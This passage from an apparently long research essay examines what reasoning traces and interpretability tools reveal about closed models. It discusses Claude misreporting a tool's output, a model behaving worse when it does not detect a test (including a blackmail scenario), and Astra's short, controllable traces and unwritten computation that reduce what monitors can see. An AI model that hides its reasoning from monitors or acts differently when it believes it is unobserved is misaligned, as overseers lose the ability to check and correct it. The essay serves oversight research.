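Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes in plain language the company's first detailed studies of this kind, which covered Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that answers without a separate reasoning trace. The researchers broke the model's activations into features and drew *attribution graphs*, maps of how features raise or lower one another between the prompt and the next token. They then changed some features to see whether the output changed as expected from the graph.

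In one experiment, Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active at the end of this line, before the model had started the next one. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line leading up to "habit" instead. They also inserted features for a chosen word into 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of them. This fits the finding of Xu and colleagues that open models mostly look a short way ahead, but it isn't evidence that a model plans the length of a long trace.

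When Haiku added 36 and 59, some features estimated a sum near 92 while others computed the last digit, 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. But it wrote that explanation after the answer. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can affect it, so this result doesn't show that traces are equally unreliable.

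Haiku could also do more than one step of a calculation without writing out the intermediate results. Given (4 + 5) * 3, it computed 9 internally, used it to get 27, and wrote only the answer.

### A false tool result

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used attribution graphs to explain odd behaviour from testing. In one test, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a mathematics problem when the right answer was 491, but Opus 4.6 wrote that the tool had returned 491.

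Features related to deception were active, so the researchers checked whether the model had misreported the tool's result on purpose. The attribution graph pointed to two competing computations. One used the tool's output and favoured a number ending in 92. The other used an answer the model had worked out while reading the question, before it called the tool. It favoured a number ending in 91, which the model reported.

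This matches the open-model finding that an answer can be present in the activations well before it appears in the text. However, Boppana and colleagues measured this over hundreds of questions, while the Claude result comes from a single example. Anthropic doesn't report suppressing the earlier computation to see whether the model would then write 492.

The researchers then used an *activation oracle*, a copy of the model fine-tuned to describe in words what an activation represents. For the activation just after "491", the oracle described an assistant giving a subtly wrong answer. Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.6 recognised the discrepancy once it had written the number. But the activation also carries information about the preceding text, in which 491 follows 492, so the oracle's description may be a guess based on what such a mismatch usually means.

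An outsider who controls the tool could reproduce the mismatch and see it in the model's reply. The reply alone would not show whether the model had deliberately misreported the tool's result or an earlier answer had overridden it.

### Computing 24 and writing 48

Opus 4.6's training provides a clearer example of a model computing one answer and writing another. On a problem about the area of a triangle, the model repeatedly derived 24, wrote 48, and remarked that it had written the wrong number. In its final reply, it derived 24 in one line and gave 48 as the answer in the next.

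The right answer was 24, but training had rewarded 48 because of a faulty label. The attribution graph linked the written answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. Anthropic concludes that the model had memorised the wrong answer. It calls this behaviour *answer thrashing* and does not expect to see it often outside training.

As in the open models that settle early, the answer was available before the reasoning began, and the reasoning didn't change it. In R1, though, the trace eventually reached the same answer, whereas here the trace kept contradicting it. An early-answering test would probably find 48 at both the start and the end of this trace, which would make the trace look like a justification of an answer already chosen, even though it contained a correct derivation of a different answer. Such episodes would also add reasoning tokens without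 improving the answer.

### Influences that Claude does not write down

Macar and colleagues found that a hint could change an open model's answer without appearing in its trace. Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested can have a similar effect. Anthropic's researchers steered the model against a direction that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations. In automated audits, the model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved moderately more. Steering with random directions had much smaller effects. In three narrower tests, including a blackmail scenario, misbehaviour stayed near zero under all the steering the researchers tried.

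To look for awareness that the model had not put into words, they took 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript and ran the activation oracle on them. If even one of the 50 descriptions suggested a test, they counted the transcript as aware. The resulting rate was very high, and included many transcripts that never mentioned a test. But this rule can turn a small error rate into a large one. If the oracle wrongly suggested a test for 2% of tokens, independently each time, the share of transcripts wrongly counted would be

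1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Anthropic gives no error rate for this measure, but steering lowered the count, which suggests that at least part of the signal is real. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again reports that reasoning about being graded is significant and "not always verbalized".

Evidence about doubt is weaker. During Opus 4.6's training, features related to uncertainty became more active on tasks that reward honesty about what the model doesn't know. Open models have features with similar labels, but Anthropic does not report whether Claude's features make it backtrack or reason for longer. Ma and colleagues' objection to trusting a single feature's label also applies here.

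### GPT-6 Astra's traces

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra's raw traces with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. At medium effort, Astra's traces were substantially shorter, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. At most trace lengths, a monitor that saw only the prompt and the trace could infer less about Astra's behaviour than about Sol's.

OpenAI attributes most of this gap to short traces that leave out the evidence a monitor needs. In three sets of tests, the gap largely closed when the two models wrote longer traces of equal length. It remained in two others, including a set of health questions called Patient Opinion. On those questions, an addition to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in the traces looked independent of the addition.

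This closely matches the effect of hints on open models, although OpenAI did not test whether the influence built up gradually. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the addition more often than Sol's did, so a visible reply can sometimes reveal an influence that the hidden trace omits.

Astra also has more control over what it writes while reasoning. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about the trace's content or style 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked for the official known by a certain nickname. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right name. Open models also need little reasoning for recall questions, but their traces tend to be about the question.

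OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning reduced this kind of control by more than a factor of ten in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, which is open, but in Astra control increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, and is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the traces.

### Recurrent depth

Some of Astra's reasoning may never reach the trace because of its architecture. According to Fortune (2026), the technology publication The Information first reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt. The repeated passes add to the number of steps behind each token:

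steps per token = layers used once + (repeated layers × number of passes)

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much sequential computation a model can do between pieces of readable text. If a model has 60 layers and runs 20 of them three times, it performs 40 + 20 × 3 = 100 sequential steps for each token instead of 60, and the extra 40 leave no text.

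OpenAI does not use the term "recurrent depth" in the system card's section on monitorability. It says that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's increased control over its trace, and that this increase is correlated with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning. This statement covers only control, so the architecture may still have contributed to the shorter traces or to the ability to work without them, which extra passes would be more likely to affect. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes a broader claim from the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak, who attributes the whole decline in monitorability to more intelligent models, not to architecture.

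OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That limits how much recurrent depth can add, but does not show how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.6 Sol. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives other reasons for the decline. Models now mix reasoning with tool use and conversation, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are also better at managing their own reasoning, and improved pretraining lets them solve more problems without written reasoning.

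### Fewer tokens for the same work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra competition mathematics problems to solve without a reasoning trace. It estimated that Astra has a 50% chance of solving a problem that takes a person 30.9 minutes, a measure called the model's *time horizon*. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. Outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI does not offer Astra with reasoning off and has no current plans to.

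If Astra can do this much without writing, its token counts need a different interpretation. A rough model, which is an inference and not a published result, is

reasoning tokens ≈ k × (steps the problem needs − steps the model can do unwritten)

with a minimum of zero, where k is the number of tokens per written step. Let k be 50, and take one problem that needs 6 steps and another that needs 12. A model that can do 4 steps unwritten uses 100 tokens on the first problem and 400 on the second. A model that can do 10 uses none on the first and 100 on the second. The second model hasn't done less work, and its count can no longer distinguish a 6-step problem from a 2-step one.

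Such a model could answer 19 to the question about 66666 with an empty trace. It might have considered 20 first, but the trace would contain no sentence to delete or "Wait" to count. Even someone with the raw trace could find that the answer was already fixed at the earliest point where the trace could be cut. An outsider would see the same answer at low and high effort, and could not tell whether the model settled on its answer early in a long trace or hardly needed the trace.

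Harder problems should still produce readable traces. OpenAI reports no evidence that Astra can use unrelated text to hide the reasoning a task requires. The institute could generally follow Astra's raw traces, though they were more compressed than Sol's and had more unclear phrases. Compression also helps explain the lower token counts, since the same written steps take fewer tokens.

### What the laboratories choose to publish

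The Claude examples show that certain mechanisms can operate in a closed model, but not how often they do. Anthropic's researchers started from unusual behaviour and looked for an explanation, so the examples are not a random sample of Claude's reasoning. They also don't show how many other investigations produced no clear result.

The tools may also be biased. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of a later Anthropic report, objects that many of the evaluators come from the same model family as the model they judge, so they may share its assumptions. This concern also applies to the work on Opus 4.6, where the activation oracle and the model that graded its descriptions were both versions of Claude. OpenAI likewise used GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor Astra.

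The size of the effect also varies between tests. The UK institute found that Astra followed instructions about its trace in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%, a ratio of 1.9. In OpenAI's test, the ratio was 3.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as one of the models best able to control their thinking among those the company has tested. Anthropic treats this as "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor. Ranking it against Astra would require running the same test on both.

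Pachocki says OpenAI hid the traces of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to protect them from pressure to supervise their content, and secondarily to prevent distillation. If everyone could read the traces, OpenAI would have more reason to train them to look acceptable, and such training can teach a model to hide bad intentions. This is a good reason not to show raw traces to every user, but a weak reason to deny independent researchers controlled access.

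OpenAI already gives some outside testers limited access to its models' reasoning traces. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its traces on two of those days. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison for how often Astra mentioned being tested.

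## When does matching behaviour show a shared mechanism?

Outsiders have to infer a closed model's mechanisms from its behaviour, which is risky. One model might answer the question about 66666 by converting the number to decimal, and another by counting four bits per digit and dropping the leading zero. Both would answer 19 every time, and their traces might have the same length.

Cognitive scientists have long faced the same problem with human minds, and *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) uses a distinction from one of them, Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, roughly the basic operations on which the algorithm runs. Tests on a closed model can establish weak equivalence at most, and only for the inputs tested. Barez,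 Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that two models may behave identically while one relies on a general method and the other on a brittle shortcut. The most useful test inputs are therefore those for which the rival mechanisms would produce different outputs.

### How far a match should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × P(signature | mechanism) / P(signature | no mechanism)

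Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a closed model sets the length of its reasoning before it starts. If it does, longer reasoning on hard questions is 95% likely. If it doesn't, the pattern is still 90% likely, because difficulty alone can produce it. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so seeing the pattern raises the researcher's belief from 50% to 51%.

Ten independent matches of this strength would raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 63%. But matches on ten sets of hard questions would not be independent, since difficulty could explain all of them. One failed match would be more informative than one success. The pattern would be missing 5% of the time under the hypothesis and 10% of the time otherwise, so a failure would lower the probability from 50% to 33%.

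A rarer signature is stronger evidence. If a model's first word affects the length of its trace, token counts might form two peaks that recur across unrelated questions. Suppose this pattern is 40% likely with the mechanism and 4% likely without it. Observing it would raise a 50% belief in the mechanism to 91%, but would raise a 5% belief to only 34%.

The 4% is the hardest number to estimate because it averages over every rival explanation, including ones nobody has thought of. For example, a provider might split requests between two models without disclosing it, with one model reasoning at greater length. If such a split has a 20% chance of existing when the first-word mechanism is absent, and always produces the two peaks, the 4% becomes 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.04, or about 23%. The observation then raises a 50% belief in the mechanism to only 63%.

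### Open models disagree with one another

Open models don't all work in the same way, which makes it harder to infer from them how a closed one works. Gemma, for example, usually settles on its answer much earlier in its trace than gpt-oss-20b does. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trained probes on activations from the end of the trace to identify which option a hint had suggested. The probes were more than 86% accurate in every setting for Qwen and Gemma, but less accurate for Llama, which may process the hint differently. A closed model that follows hints could resemble Qwen and Gemma, or it could resemble Llama.

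Models from the same developer don't always behave alike either. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) tested when AI agents choose to act in public forums. When a challenge was visible, OpenAI's closed models declined to act more often, while its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b declined less often and showed the largest shift in the study.

Even a single model may use different mechanisms for the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, on several variants of the same task. Circuits from one variant often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another, although the study found no two entirely separate mechanisms for arithmetic. A signature that appears on one set of questions may therefore be weak evidence of how the model answers a differently worded set.

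### Treating an open model as closed

Researchers can test how well behaviour reveals mechanism by treating an open model as if it were closed. They would use only its answers and token counts to predict what its activations show, then check the prediction against the activations. Repeating this on many models would replace the invented probabilities above with measured ones.

Suppose 8 of 20 open models have a mechanism, and its signature appears in 6 of those 8 and in 3 of the other 12. The signature is then three times as common in models with the mechanism (75% against 25%), so finding it in a closed model would raise a 50% belief that the model has the mechanism to 75%. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1 to 9. Models from one family provide less evidence than independent ones, so a dozen R1 distillations would add little.

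*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) makes a related comparison in 11 open models, though not with reasoning traces. The models received 400 items, half about evaluation and half about deployment. Manek measured how well a direction in the activations separated the two kinds, and asked each model to classify the items.

| Model | AUROC from activations | Accuracy of the model's answers |
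|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 50.8% |

Across all 11 models, the correlation between the answer score and the activation score is about −0.09, so a model's answers did not predict its activation score. Eleven models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and Llama 3.2 1B gave usable answers to only 60% of the items. Manek also reports the activation score from each model's best layer, which tends to inflate it.

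In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tried to find the step where wrong traces from two small reasoning models went wrong. No single probe of the models' activations located that step more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the trace. Both methods could be missing most of what the activations contain, so this result doesn't show that length reveals the same information.

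*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows that whether probes outperform visible output can depend on the task. When models generated answers in the ordinary way, ten features of the visible text did at least as well as probes. In another task, a model judged a statement about where an ant would end up after moving around a grid. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's output 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow silently, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, so probing the activations added little.

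Token counts can also hide a difference that activations show. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* measured how directly a model's activations move from the start of its reasoning to the end:

directness = distance between first and last activation / total distance travelled

Across six reasoning models, the median correlation between directness and difficulty on programming problems was −0.73. Most of that correlation came from length, because longer paths tend to be less direct. After the researchers adjusted for length, the correlation became +0.41, compared with −0.04 in ordinary models. Token counts alone could not have shown this reversal. The contrast between reasoning and ordinary models was much weaker in mathematics and almost absent in logic problems.

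None of these studies carries out the full calibration, which would use only final answers and token counts from reasoning models. The calibration should also fit the prediction on all model families but one, test it on the family left out, and repeat this for each family. A closed model usually belongs to a family the researcher hasn't studied, so testing the prediction only within families already studied would be too easy.

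### When one model is too large to open

A 2026 competition produced something close to this calibration by accident. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), participants predict from a model's behaviour and activations whether its success on a mathematics problem is robust. In the version that Ishraq and colleagues entered, a correct answer counts as robust if no kind of rewriting of the problem lowers the model's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and as spurious if any kind lowers it by at least 25 points.

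Ishraq and colleagues used their difficulty probes on four small models, predicting that answers to easier problems would be robust. The competition also included gpt-oss-120b, but its weights needed 218 gigabytes of memory and their setup had only 95, so they submitted one fixed prediction for each effort level, spurious at low effort and robust at medium and high.

| Models | Test cases | Right with fixed predictions | Right in the final entry |
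|---|---|---|---|
| Four small models | 10 | 5 | 7, using probes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11 | 7 | 7, using fixed predictions |

The fixed predictions for gpt-oss-120b don't show that activations are unnecessary, because the researchers chose them by submitting trial entries that the organisers scored on the same cases. On a separate set of labelled cases, the low-effort prediction was right only two times out of seven.

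They also used one model as a stand-in for another by applying the probe from Qwen3.5-4B to the problems given to gpt-oss-120b. The total in the competition stayed the same. On 37 separate cases, the probe was right 26 times, fixed predictions 25 times, and a rule based on the number of characters in the problem 27 times, so Qwen's activations gave no measurable advantage over counting characters.

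Even if the borrowed probe had worked, it would not have shown that the two models shared a mechanism, because robustness seems to depend mainly on the problem. Whenever two models had labels for the same competition problem, the labels agreed. The link between robustness and difficulty also changed between sets of problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.88 on the competition problems but 0.35 on a set of MATH problems, where the easier ones tended to be less robust. A calibration therefore needs new kinds of question as well as new models.

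### Pairing open internals with closed behaviour

Some researchers study a mechanism in open models and then give closed models a similar behavioural test. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanist*, using an AI system that designs and runs interpretability experiments. In one example, the prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The fact question is where the final is, and the belief question is where James thinks it is.

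In Pythia-1B, an open model, switching off one attention head cut accuracy on belief questions from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on fact questions stayed at 71%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on fact questions from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on belief questions to 100%. The researchers found similar heads in OLMo and Qwen2.5.

| Model | Fact questions | Belief questions | Heads linked to fact questions |
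|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.9% | 99.8% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 96.9% | 9 |
| OLMo-7B | 98.7% | 76.4% | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 49.3% | Unknown |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.6% | 54.9% | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 69.3% | Unknown |

Wang, Fang and colleagues infer that the failures are widespread and that the mechanism is general across open model families. They label the closed models "Behaviour only" and say that nobody can directly analyse these models' internal mechanisms. In the table, three open models answered nearly every fact question correctly, but the number of heads involved ranged from 3 to 25. GPT-5.4's score of 100% therefore doesn't show how it separates fact from belief.

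It is also hard to tell whether the closed models' low belief scores mean they lack a working belief head, because the open and closed models took different tests. The researchers compared the probabilities of two completions for the open models, but gave the closed models multiple-choice questions, and only about facts those models had already answered correctly. A model trained to correct false statements might also give the true location when asked what James thinks.

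In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) used both behavioural and internal evidence to study how models describe their own processing. In 145 runs, Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Thinking produced overlapping vocabulary, including "loop" and "shimmer". When Llama 3.1 described its own processing, its use of "loop" words correlated at 0.44 with how similar in size successive activations were. The correlation was near zero when it used the same words to describe other things.

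Qwen 2.5 used different words, such as "mirror", which tracked a different property of its activations. So even if a word tracks something inside Claude, we can't infer from the open models what it tracks. The runs on closed models show that the vocabulary recurs, but not that it corresponds to anything in their activations.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured directly how well open models represent closed ones. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question they calculated

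ℓ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

They then removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded the change in ℓ, called the sentence's attribution. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 60%, ℓ falls from 2.2 to 0.4, so the sentence's attribution is 1.8.

For pairs of one open and one closed model, one model's ℓ typically explained 67% of the variation in the other's, compared with only 40% for attributions. Models that agree on an answer therefore often rely on different sentences. Part of the gap between the two percentages arises because both models can distinguish "yes" questions from "no" questions. Across all pairs, among questions that shared the same correct answer and that both models got right, attributions agreed more closely than ℓ did.

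Models with similar internals did not always have similar attributions either. Average attention patterns in one open model typically explained 90% of the variation in another's, but less than 1% of the variation in attributions. Finding a receiver head in every open model would therefore be weak evidence about which sentences change a closed model's answer.

An open model could sometimes predict well which sentence in a passage most influenced a closed model. When one sentence strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, Qwen identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time. Chance was 29%, and a simple word-overlap rule reached 63%. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time.

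### Can a closed model refute a claim about mechanism?

Michaelov and colleagues argue that nobody can study a closed model's mechanisms, because versions change, components are hidden and internal states are withheld. They add that if no inference from such work is reliable, it isn't clear what anyone learns from it.

Some researchers already choose their models for these reasons. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) left out GPT models because an unannounced update could explain differences between runs on different days, and because its probes needed the raw reasoning. It ran Gemini 3.8 Flash only once, through an API, and didn't claim that the result would repeat.

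This argument is strong against anyone who claims to have identified a closed model's mechanism, but weaker against someone who tries to refute a limited prediction. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for existence proofs, which show that a system can do something at least once. A counterexample to a universal claim is an existence proof. For example, the falling token counts on HorizonMath refute the claim that reasoning systems always use more tokens on harder problems, even if the provider later changes or retires the models.

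Refuting a mechanism takes more assumptions. Suppose calibration on open models shows that when a model settles on its answer before reasoning, its low-effort and high-effort answers differ on at most 10% of questions. A researcher tests a closed model on 100 questions and finds that the two answers differ on 30. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of 30 or more differences would be less than one in a million.

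The result shows that something in the prediction is wrong, but there are several possible reasons. The model may not settle early, the rule from open models may not apply to it, or the provider may have changed the system between runs. Alternating low-effort and high-effort requests makes a change of system unlikely to be the explanation. Testing the 10% rule on open model families not used to set it would show how far to trust it. The researcher can then be more confident that the early-settling hypothesis is what failed.

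Chlenski and colleagues make a similar point about representations, that API data can show that two models diverge but not how. Their method needs token probabilities, so they left out Claude and GPT-5. An outsider could estimate the probability of a "yes" from how often such a model answers "yes" in repeated runs. This substitute is inferred from their method, and it would be imprecise when a model almost always gives the same answer.

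A refutation also holds only for the conditions tested. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Similarly, a closed model that fails the effort test on competition mathematics might still settle on an answer early for recall questions.
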